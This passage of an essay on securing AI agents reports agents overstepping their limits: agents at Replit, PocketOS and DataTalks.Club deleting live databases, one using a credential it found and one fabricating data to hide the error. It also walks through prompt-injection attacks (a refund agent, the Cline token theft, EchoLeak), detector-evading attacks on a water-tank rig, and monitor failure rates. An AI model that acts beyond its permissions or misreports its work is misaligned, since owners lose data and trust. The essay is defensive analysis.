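4. If the plan depends on what the complaint contains, a second model reads it and answers a question. This quarantined model has no tools, and FIDES can force its answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no.
5. Before each consequential tool call, a policy engine examines the labels. The call goes ahead only if the decision to make it, and every argument that the policy protects, is trusted.

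The policy can treat a tool's arguments differently. For an e-mail tool, it might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted message text. To prevent leaks, FIDES gives each piece of data a second label that lists who may read it.

The quarantined model lets the refund agent act on a complaint, which Biba's strict rule would forbid. The planning model queries it for a yes or no on whether the customer reports damage. That answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, and the shop can write a policy that accepts it. The planning model then takes the amount and the account from the order record.

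In the coffee-machine case, the fake note can still turn a refusal into an approval. It can't raise the amount, send the money to another account or add further commands. Any customer can already lie about damage in plain words, so a fraudster gains almost nothing from the injection.

CaMeL uses the same two-model division, which the programmer Simon Willison had proposed as the dual-LLM pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model writes a program and never reads untrusted data directly. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and blocks calls that would break the policy. Text from a stranger can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it.

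### The tasks that protection costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals. They paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, placed the injection in data that the agent would read, and recorded whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

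Running OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 of the injected goals, while FIDES with policy checks carried out none. These figures exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed without an attack. Its last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

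| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Bank | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

An agent that resists manipulation is less available for its job. FIDES completes 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for a basic agent without policy checks, which is what most people would otherwise use. The 8% gain in completed tasks that Costa and colleagues stress is relative to the basic agent under policy checks.

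The lost tasks have two causes. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids, so a more capable model can't complete them either. In travel booking, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, almost as many as the unprotected agent completed with GPT-4o. Better models should continue to reduce losses from mishandled variables.

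Later tests confirm that CaMeL protects agents from attacks but reduces the number of tasks they complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's design completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in the bank setting. Their alternative keeps its checks on all the time, completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Unlike CaMeL, it has machine-checked proofs that its label tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues also describe two ways to leak a secret despite CaMeL's tracking.

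*SPA* (2026) raises the question of whether flow control prevents enough attacks to justify the loss in completed tasks. Its agent completed 53% of tasks without flow control, and four attacks succeeded. With flow control, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 29%, a reduction of almost half.

Newer models may also need less help against familiar attacks. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because leading models now resist the benchmark's standard injections without any defence. In APPA's own tests, though, agents with permissive controls completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks still succeeded. APPA's design, which lets an agent recover after the policy blocks a step, completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack in one demanding set of trials, compared with 36% to 45% for a version of FIDES.

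CaMeL and FIDES can also increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted them to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token count, and FIDES added 29.6 times that count because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces FIDES as an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents, so companies can already try the method. When the policy blocks a call, the software can ask a person to approve or reject it, so the task is delayed rather than lost. People who face many such requests may start approving them without reading, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The software also records the labels and the policy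 decision for each call. In the coffee-machine case, that record would show that the approval had come from the complaint.

Microsoft's version treats a data source as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label it, which is risky. A de-energise-to-trip safety system instead defaults to a safe state, so a broken wire closes the valve. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted.

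Whether the shop should use flow control depends mostly on how often attacks would succeed without it. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a day, ten contain an injection, and each successful injection costs £200. Suppose also that flow control sends an extra 240 claims a day to staff, in line with SPA's loss of 24 percentage points, and that each takes £2 of staff time. Flow control then costs £480 a day. If four attacks in 949 succeed without it, as in SPA's test, it prevents about £8 of losses a day. If a third succeed, which is within the range in APPA's tests, it prevents about £670. It breaks even at a success rate of 24%, or at a far lower rate if the agent could empty the shop's bank account.

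### Trusted sources with false readings

Labels record where data came from, not whether it is true, so they do little to protect the dosing agent from altered readings. The waterworks would naturally label its own chlorine meter as trusted, and the policy engine would then approve every dose the agent based on those readings. If the waterworks labelled the meter as untrusted, the agent could not set a dose at all.

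The plant needs other evidence about the water. An ordinary program could raise an alarm when the reading doubles within five minutes although the dose has not changed. An attacker could avoid this alarm by raising the reading 1% a day, which would double it in 70 days. A technician who tested a water sample by hand every week would have a good chance of catching this, because after four weeks the meter would read 32% too high.

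Robots and vehicles face a harder version of this problem, because their cameras take in whatever is in front of them. Schneier's talk mentioned stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used crafted text to make robots controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog, take actions their safeguards should have prevented. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports a similar weakness in agents that read a screen. A fake cookie notice and a pattern of altered pixels both got past defences that compared several interpretations of the same screen. The pixel attack worked even against the strictest setting, which raised many false alarms.

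All of these cases were demonstrations by researchers, not criminal attacks on vehicles in service. The experimental studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed concentrate on prompts, memory and tools, so physical attacks have had less testing. The screen results still matter for vehicles because they show that an attacker can leave the agent's plan intact and change what the agent sees while carrying it out. A car can't avoid acting on untrusted images, because every image of the road shows a place that other people can alter.

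### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry describes the loss as permanent, but Lemkin later recovered the data.

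Nobody had attacked the agent, so there was no prompt injection for trust labels to catch. This was still an integrity failure, even in the narrow sense, because the agent changed data against its owner's explicit instructions. The database accepted the command because it checks credentials, not instructions given in a conversation. If the freeze had suspended the agent's permission to write to the database, the same bad decision would have produced only an error message.

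An incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, followed a similar course. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the published account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met an obstacle, which Gizmochina describes as a mismatch in account credentials. The agent searched the company's code and found an access token in a separate file. It used the token to send the hosting company a single command, which deleted a storage volume and with it the live database and all volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and intervene.

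When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it admitted to skipping basic checks and acting on guesses, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The token is better evidence. Whatever led to the decision, the agent could carry it out because a file it could access held a credential powerful enough to delete live data.

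OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records another case, again largely from the founder's own account. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a website for people who work with data. He was using Claude Code to move a server when the agent ran commands that deleted the live infrastructure and its backups.

Safety engineers would call the backup problem at both companies a common-cause failure, because the same agent could destroy the original and the copy. A backup under a separate account, which no credential the agent could find would unlock, would have survived the deletion, and the company would have faced only an interruption while staff restored the data.

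## When confidentiality still has to come first

The access token that the PocketOS agent found would also have worked for a stranger, because the hosting company's computers can't identify who is using it. Anyone who obtains a credential can issue commands that the system accepts as authorised, so a loss of confidentiality becomes a loss of integrity.

Confidentiality may not belong at the bottom of the ranking, even in a plant whose data few thieves would want. Knowledge of the plant helps attackers hide what they do to it, and nobody can undo a leak.

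### Stolen credentials

This sequence happened to Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, someone reportedly used prompt injection against an AI agent that sorted the project's bug reports, tampered with stored files that its automated build process reuses, and so obtained credentials for publishing new versions.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) describes what followed. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the outsider published an update to Cline's command-line program on npm, the registry where developers normally get it. The update added one instruction, which installed an unrelated program called OpenClaw. Cline's developers released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

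OpenClaw isn't malicious, so the incident did little damage, but the same instruction could have installed almost anything. The stolen token let an attacker who had manipulated one bug-sorting agent make an unauthorised change on every computer that installed the update.

Attackers use the same route into plants. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other departments, describes how groups such as Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, steal the files that hold an office network's accounts and passwords. If the plant accepts the same accounts, the intruders can then move into its control network.

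CISA recommends separate account systems for office and plant, vaults that store and regularly replace important passwords, and access that expires after a short time. An AI agent's credentials also need to stay out of the text that the model reads. The online shop's payment software could attach the credential after the permission check, so that the refund agent never sees it. A fraudster could still trick the agent into making a bad refund, but couldn't get the credential from it.

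Someone who ranks integrity first could accept all of this, because protecting passwords is part of preventing unauthorised changes. Passwords are also only a tiny share of a plant's information, and the argument so far does not justify hiding a network diagram or last month's pressure readings.

### What a hidden attack requires

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) give that reason in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*. They classify attacks on a control system along the three axes of what they call the attack space: how well the attacker already knows the plant's behaviour, which data the attacker can read, and which data the attacker can alter or block.

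In their model, a detector works alongside the controller. It uses equations for the plant to predict each sensor reading and raises an alarm when the difference between prediction and reading passes a threshold. The attacker wants to push the plant into an unsafe state while keeping that difference small.

Jamming, which blocks messages between the devices, requires almost no knowledge because the attacker doesn't have to understand the messages. The gaps are easy to detect, though staff may blame a poor connection. A concealed attack is much harder because the readings must still look normal while the plant malfunctions. The attacker needs either recordings of genuine readings or a model good enough to calculate which readings won't trigger the detector.

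Teixeira and colleagues tried four attacks on a laboratory rig with two pumps and four water tanks. The two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones, and the sensors measure only the lower tanks. The table also includes the covert attack, which they place in the attack space but did not test.

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Data to read | Data to alter or block | Result on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
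| Jamming | None | None | Sensor messages | Levels hardly changed |
| Replay | None for the false readings | Readings to record | The same readings | Upper tank emptied, no alarm |
| Bias injection | Long-run response of plant and detector | None | One pump command and one reading | Upper tank overflowed, no alarm |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact equations of the plant | None | All pump commands | Upper tank emptied before the alarm |
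| Covert | Plant, controller and detector in full | Sensor and command data | Sensor and command data | Not staged |

The jamming attack blocked 90% of the sensor messages. The controller reused the last reading it received, which worked well because the tanks were running at a constant set point. This would probably work less well while a plant is starting up.

In the replay attack, the attacker recorded normal readings from a lower tank and played them back while draining the upper tank that feeds it. The playback continued until the water returned to its usual level. The attacker needed no equations but had to know which tank affected which sensor.

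The zero-dynamics attack relies on exact knowledge of the plant's equations. At each time step *k*, the attacker adds *gν*ᵏ to the pump commands, where *g* sets how the false commands divide between the pumps and *ν* sets how fast they grow. The attacker calculates both from the equations so that the changes cancel out at the sensors. On the rig, one pump sent less water to an upper tank, which drained, while the other sent more water directly to the tank below, so the measured level barely moved.

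The disturbance dies away if the magnitude of *ν* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. At a magnitude of 1.1, the disturbance would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The upper tank ran dry about 25 seconds after the attack began. The alarm threshold was crossed only after that, when a pump reached its limit and the attacker's equations stopped matching the rig.

Bias injection requires less knowledge. The attacker slowly adds a constant error to a command and a reading, and only needs to know how much the plant and the detector will eventually respond. Under this attack, the rig's upper tank overflowed after about two and a half minutes.

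A refinery is much harder to describe with equations than four tanks in a laboratory. This makes the hidden attacks harder in practice, but it also makes the refinery's drawings and records more valuable to an attacker, who could hardly work out the plant's behaviour from outside. IOActive points out that Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of the controllers' configurations and the centrifuges' tolerances.

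The setting of the waterworks' chlorine alarm is a simpler secret of this kind. An attacker who has seen it doesn't have to guess how slowly to falsify the reading without setting off the alarm.

A plant can defend against replay by authenticating its sensor readings instead of hiding them. If each sensor signs its readings along with the time, the controller can reject an old recording even when anyone can read the data. This is usually more worthwhile than encrypting every pressure value. But integrity still depends on keeping the signing keys secret, because an attacker who steals a key can sign false readings.

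### Plant data that leaves the plant

Confidentiality could come last in industrial control partly because the data stayed on a closed network. Dale Peterson, who once complained that most control systems had no integrity, now expects AI to end that isolation.

In a conference keynote, Peterson (2026) described a demonstration in which someone asked Anthropic's model Claude to find a factory's largest gap between planned and actual production in the previous month and its five most likely causes. Claude took the schedule from one system and the output from another, then searched several more for explanations. The project took less than a week instead of months. Peterson expects companies to approve many projects that used to cost too much, and thinks the benefits will be too large for security staff to refuse.

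Peterson also suggests letting agents query the inventory of a plant's devices and software versions, for instance to learn why one production line stops more often than the others. An intruder could use the same inventory to find devices with known weaknesses. Someone who gained control of the agent could get it with a one-sentence request, without breaking into each system separately.

In July 2026 Peterson wrote that "the C in CIA is now important even in OT", because many industrial AI projects exist to share data outside the plant's traditional boundary. Peterson fears that companies will build a trial without security, then expand it unchanged because they still think of the plant as closed. Peterson watches manufacturers closely, and manufacturing is moving faster than most sectors, but this is a forecast and doesn't show that such leaks have already caused many attacks.

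Governments had given similar warnings. In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ACSC) ask operators to prioritize engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams. This data has lasting value to an attacker.

Measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow usually matter for a shorter time. But a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer, even if the company deletes the original file. The guidance also warns that collecting a plant's data in one place helps attackers plan more precise damage. It advises operators to keep sensitive data out of models that other companies host, and to settle by contract whether a supplier may train on their data.

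For the dosing agent, this means checking what data its supplier receives. A competent engineer could probably use a year of routine doses and chlorine readings to estimate how the water responds to a change in dose, which is much of what a bias injection attack requires. The supplier may need the readings to improve the agent, but it has no obvious need for the network diagram.

### Secrets that nobody can take back

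Staff can restart a stopped service and can often restore an altered record from a backup. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from ASD's ACSC, points out that an intruder who has been in the network for months may have altered the backups too. But staff can at least try to restore the record, whereas the owner of a file can't undo its disclosure once a stranger has copied it.

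The harm from a leak depends on whether the owner can make the secret useless. Cline's developers did this within hours by revoking the token, and a plant can change a default password in an afternoon. A patient's medical history cannot be changed at all, and plant drawings are much harder to replace than a token or password. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an attacker who learns that address 1250 in a control system is a circuit breaker, and says such information may stay accurate for 20 years or more. It advises organisations to consider what information adversaries already hold and whether the organisation can change it.

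The fact that a leak can't be undone matters most where a leak is also the worst thing the agent is likely to do. Irreversibility alone isn't enough to put confidentiality first, because a death from contaminated water can't be undone either.

Suppose a law firm's agent reads clients' files and sends routine letters. One client is suing a builder for £300,000 and has told the firm in a confidential memo that £180,000 would be enough. The builder would have paid £250,000. An e-mail from the builder's side contains a prompt injection that asks for any notes on settlement, and the agent attaches the memo to its reply. The builder offers £180,000, and the client accepts and loses £70,000. A court might order the builder to return the memo, but the builder would still know the figure.

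The attack method is realistic. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration that a single malicious e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

The agent's other failures would usually do this firm much less harm. A solicitor can write the letter if the agent stops, and can compare a draft with the file if someone alters it. Confidentiality should therefore come first when the properties conflict, and an agent that can't establish whether an attachment is confidential shouldn't send it.

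Suppose this rule holds back 200 letters a year and each takes £30 of a solicitor's time to check. The rule then costs £6,000 a year, and pays for itself if it prevents one £70,000 leak every 11 years. The firm needs someone available to check held letters quickly, since missing a court deadline can end a claim. Reader labels like those in FIDES would also let ordinary software stop the memo from leaving the firm.

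If the agent runs on rented computers, their operator could also leak its data. Forough and colleagues explain that someone with enough control over the machine can read an agent's conversations even if the firm has installed filters. Some processors can shield a running program from the machine's operator and prove which program is running before anyone sends it a secret. Forough and colleagues find no established system that protects a whole agent this way. Such hardware also wouldn't have kept the memo confidential, because the agent itself sent it.

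A hospital would have to decide separately for each function. An agent that sends referral letters resembles the law firm's agent. But when an agent shows emergency doctors a patient's allergies, a missing or altered entry can kill the patient within minutes, and most patients would rather have a stranger see their allergies than have the doctor wait.

### Urgent commands

That delay is the main objection to putting secrecy first in a plant. Encryption takes time, and an access check can fail. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, a report on CISA's interviews with plant operators, mentions an end-to-end limit of 3 milliseconds for certain messages that protect electrical equipment. If an old device needed 2 milliseconds to encrypt a message and another needed 2 to decrypt it, the message would arrive too late even if the network added no delay.

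Operators also worry about certificates, the digital documents that verify a device's identity and expire after a set period. If nobody renews one in time, a controller might discard a genuine safety message. ASD's ACSC (2025) wants products to "fail loudly" when a certificate expires but to let critical processes continue.

CISA's zero trust guidance says that encryption inside a control network is often secondary. It says signing is usually more important and generally safer, because an expired certificate needn't stop operations if the messages remain readable. But some operators fear that signing would break the 3-millisecond limit on devices with slow processors, so the objection about delay applies to some integrity checks as well as to encryption.

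The objection is decisive for the control path, the route an urgent command takes from an operator or safety system to the equipment. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", and 62443 likewise requires that security measures not harm essential functions.

Most of the plant's secrets can have strong protection without affecting that path. A network diagram can take longer than 3 milliseconds to arrive, and last month's readings can reach a supplier several seconds late without harm. CISA requires encryption for data entering or leaving the control network, especially over other companies' lines. Within the network, any necessary encryption would mainly cover the parts of a message that reveal what a command does, such as device addresses, and leave rapidly changing measurements readable.

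The joint guidance from December 2025 also recommends that the plant push data out rather than give an outside AI system a standing connection into the control network. This protects the pumps if someone takes over the supplier's computers, but the supplier still has to guard the exported data.

Where people may need a secret urgently, the owner can allow emergency access and review its use afterwards. CISA suggests that industrial plants use "break-glass" accounts, which work for a limited time and leave a detailed record. A hospital can let an emergency doctor open any patient's record immediately and give the reason the next morning. Some staff will misuse this to look up a neighbour or a celebrity, but the hospital accepts that risk because otherwise a doctor may have to guess a patient's allergies.

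## When stopping an agent is safer than letting it continue

Before an AI agent starts work, its owner can decide when a warning should halt it, much as a hospital sets its rules for emergency access in advance. The decision depends on how likely a warning is to be real, how much harm a halt would prevent, and how much harm it would cause.

### A rule for halting

Suppose a monitor warns that an agent is about to do something dangerous, and let *p* be the probability that the warning is real. If it is real, continuing causes harm *H*. Halting leaves a smaller harm *R*, because some of the damage has already happened or will happen anyway. Halting also costs *K*, whether or not the warning is real. On average, continuing costs *pH* and halting costs *K* + *pR*, so the agent should stop when

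*p*(*H* − *R*) > *K*

For example, there may be a 10% chance that a fraudster has taken control of the online shop's refund agent. If so, the fraudster already has £400 and would take £5,000 in total before staff noticed, so halting refunds would save £4,600. Halting them for an hour costs £150 in staff time whether or not there is a fraudster. The expected saving is £460, which is more than £150, so the shop should halt refunds. It should do so whenever the chance of fraud is above about 3%.

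The answer changes if the halt itself is dangerous. Suppose someone stops the waterworks' dosing agent by cutting the power to the chlorine pump. *K* then includes the illness that untreated water causes, which could easily exceed the harm from a slightly wrong dose. Even a warning certain to be real would not justify stopping the agent this way.

The rule assumes that the halt works immediately, that continuing causes no loss when the warning is false, and that illness, lost money and angry customers can be measured in the same units. It also assumes that only the average loss matters. That is reasonable for a shop that makes thousands of small decisions, but not for a company that one bad decision could bankrupt. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with agents that act on stored information, therefore allows an agent to proceed only if both the expected loss is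 low and the probability of a serious loss is below a fixed limit.

People who test monitors often focus on accuracy and neglect what happens after a monitor stops an agent. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often a fresh attempt succeeds. If half of 100 attempts would fail, the monitor stops 45 of those and, by mistake, 5 that would have succeeded. These halts lose 5 successes if fresh attempts never succeed. If 80% of fresh attempts succeed, the 50 fresh attempts produce 40 successes, for a net gain of 35.

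The data from real coding agents is less encouraging. Restarting seemed to raise one model's success rate by about 2 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. Restarting lowered a second model's success rate by 42 points.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Dangerous actions are usually rare, which makes *p* much smaller than most people expect. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 safe ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,094 warnings are correct.

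Suppose a halt does 1 unit of harm. If it prevents 1,000 units when the warning is real, it prevents 9.4 on average across all warnings, so halting is right. If it prevents only 20, the average is 0.19 and halting is wrong. The break-even point is about 106 units. The same monitor might therefore be good enough to justify stopping an agent that could delete a company's live database, but not one that could send a customer the same e-mail twice.

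The result also depends heavily on how often danger occurs. If one in 100 messages to the refund agent contained a prompt injection, nearly half of this monitor's warnings would be real. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC want plant operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of real problems.

A monitor can avoid false alarms by flagging only the clearest failures, but then it misses most of the others. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor for a coding agent caught only 11.3% of failures at the setting that produced no false alarms.

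False alarms can do more harm than stopping an agent prevents, even where failures are common. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms by saving the state of each run at short intervals, then going back to try different responses from the same point. In the main tests, the arms failed in 11% to 14% of runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would do more harm than good if it wrongly stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor wrongly stopped about 7% of them.

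These robots failed only by running out of time, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. *H* was therefore small and *K* large. The result is weak evidence about a robot arm that is about to hit someone, where a reset costs the same but prevents an injury.

Intervening can also spoil work that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) counts the tasks that an intervention rescues and those it ruins, and calculates the failure rate above which intervening helps. In one case the threshold was 74%. The model failed 85% of the time on its own, so there were few successful tasks to ruin, and interventions either helped or made no difference.

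### Waiting for more information

An agent can often pause before one action while a person or another program checks the warning. Let *C* be the cost of the check, and *D* the extra harm that a real problem does in the meantime. If the check always gives the right answer, it is cheaper than halting at once when

(1 − *p*)*K* > *C* + *pD*

The left side is the saving from avoiding needless halts, and the right side is the loss from checking. In the base-rate example, suppose a check causes a loss of 0.05 and no harm happens while the agent waits. The loss per warning is then about 0.06, including the few halts that prove necessary, compared with 1 for halting every time. Checking also causes less loss than continuing, even when the preventable harm is only 20. But if a real problem would do harm of more than about 100 during the check, the agent should stop first and investigate afterwards.

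If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the action, the probability of real danger rises from 0.9% to about 47%. This holds only if the two monitors make independent mistakes, which copies of one model don't.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses two checks in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The table uses Anthropic's measured error rates and assumes that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The last column gives the preventable harm at which halting and continuing are equally good, if a halt does 1 unit of harm.

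| Monitor | Dangerous actions flagged per million | Safe actions flagged per million | Warnings that are real | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 106 |
| Claude Code, quick check only | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | 911 |
| Claude Code, both checks | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% | 49 |

The second check removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is worth using unless one dangerous action does more harm than about 7,800 needless halts. The miss rates are rough estimates because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real dangerous actions.

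People may be worse than a second program at recognizing when an agent should be stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

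Anthropic sells the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so the owner of a live system might be more careful than they were. But when someone has already clicked "approve" 50 times today, another approval probably doesn't add much information.

### When harm comes before help

Waiting helps only if the answer arrives before the harm does. Suppose the waterworks' on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to respond, and badly treated water will reach the first homes in 15. Waiting for the engineer then has the same result as letting the agent continue, as it would have during the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

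Stopping an agent late also prevents less harm. *R* rises with every minute of delay until it equals *H*, and then stopping achieves nothing. In one group of 66 failed runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found 34 in which the robot had reached a point where it could probably still have succeeded by carrying on or making a short scripted recovery. The monitors often raised the alarm after that point.

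If harm can occur before a person responds, the owner has to decide in advance whether to halt the agent automatically or accept the risk, as engineers do when they set a trip point. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to call in a person.

Another option is to slow the agent down. If the dosing agent may lower the dose by at most 5% an hour, halving the dose takes more than 13 hours, and the engineer's 20 minutes matter much less. The limit would also keep the agent from responding quickly to sudden changes in demand, so an ordinary controller would have to handle those.

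### What "stop" means for each task

A pipeline's safety system is designed to end in a specific state, with the shutoff valve closed, but an instruction to stop an agent may not specify an end state.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to convert the prices in 10,000 order records from pounds to pence, and someone halts it after 6,000. A converted £1.50 order is now listed as 150, and the refund agent, which still reads prices as pounds, could pay the customer £150. Restarting the job from the beginning would multiply the first 6,000 prices by 100 again. The shop would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started.

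Database designers solved much of this problem decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent makes the whole conversion in one transaction, halting it automatically cancels the 6,000 changes. Halting can't undo anything that happened outside the database, such as a refund. Jain and Vedam also distinguish a clean restart from one that keeps the agent's earlier edits, because the two can have different chances of success.

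The main choices between continuing and stopping completely work differently for the two tasks:

| Response | Half-finished price conversion | Dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Leaves a mixture of pounds and pence | Keeps chlorine flowing, which is safe for a while if demand is steady |
| Finish the current step | Works if the step is the whole conversion and nobody has manipulated the agent | Makes little difference, because a step is only one new set point |
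| Drop to read-only | Lets the agent report which records it changed | Lets the agent suggest doses for an operator to set |
| Hand over to simpler automation | A tested script finishes the job | An ordinary controller doses in proportion to the flow |
| Undo | Restores every price to pounds | Restores an earlier dose, but can't recall water already on its way to homes |

Holding the last setting may not be safe for long. If the pump adds 1 gram of chlorine a minute to water flowing at 1,000 litres a minute, the dose is 1 milligram per litre. When people get up in the morning and the flow doubles, the same pump setting gives only half that dose. A controller that doses in proportion to the flow avoids this.

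Holding the last dose is a worse choice if the warning concerns a falsified chlorine meter, because the attacker may have wanted that dose. The plant should then return to a dose from before the tampering began, which may be several weeks back if the attacker has been raising the reading by 1% a day.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want every plant process that uses AI to have a way back to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to switch. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, so the waterworks would have to practise the handover. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related trigger from vehicle safety standards, in which a system falls back when conditions leave the range it was designed for. A flood that makes the river unusually muddy could trigger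 such a fallback for the dosing agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a simpler default, in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a person. This suits the low-risk work to which they would restrict such agents, but it suits moving vehicles much less well, because a driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane may not be safe.

A milder response also makes false alarms less disruptive. In the robot tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the full reset with a short script in which the arm froze, put down anything it was holding and drew back. The script cut the added penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but it still wasn't clearly better than never intervening. For an agent that is using too many resources, *Learn then Bet* (2026) suggests returning the best result so far or giving the remaining work to a cheaper model.

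Claude Code's automatic check normally blocks only the flagged action and prompts the agent to find a safer way. A false alarm usually means one retry rather than the loss of an afternoon's work. Because *K* is so small, quite frequent false alarms are tolerable.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a trading program kept running. The program was conventional software, not an AI agent, but it made decisions and spent money without waiting for approval. The best account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

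The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed a new version on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed.

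In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not automatically connected to the program that sent the orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

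Staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading, because Knight had no procedure for halting it. They made things worse by removing the new version from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too. Undoing a change is safe only if the earlier state is safe, and nobody had checked whether it was.

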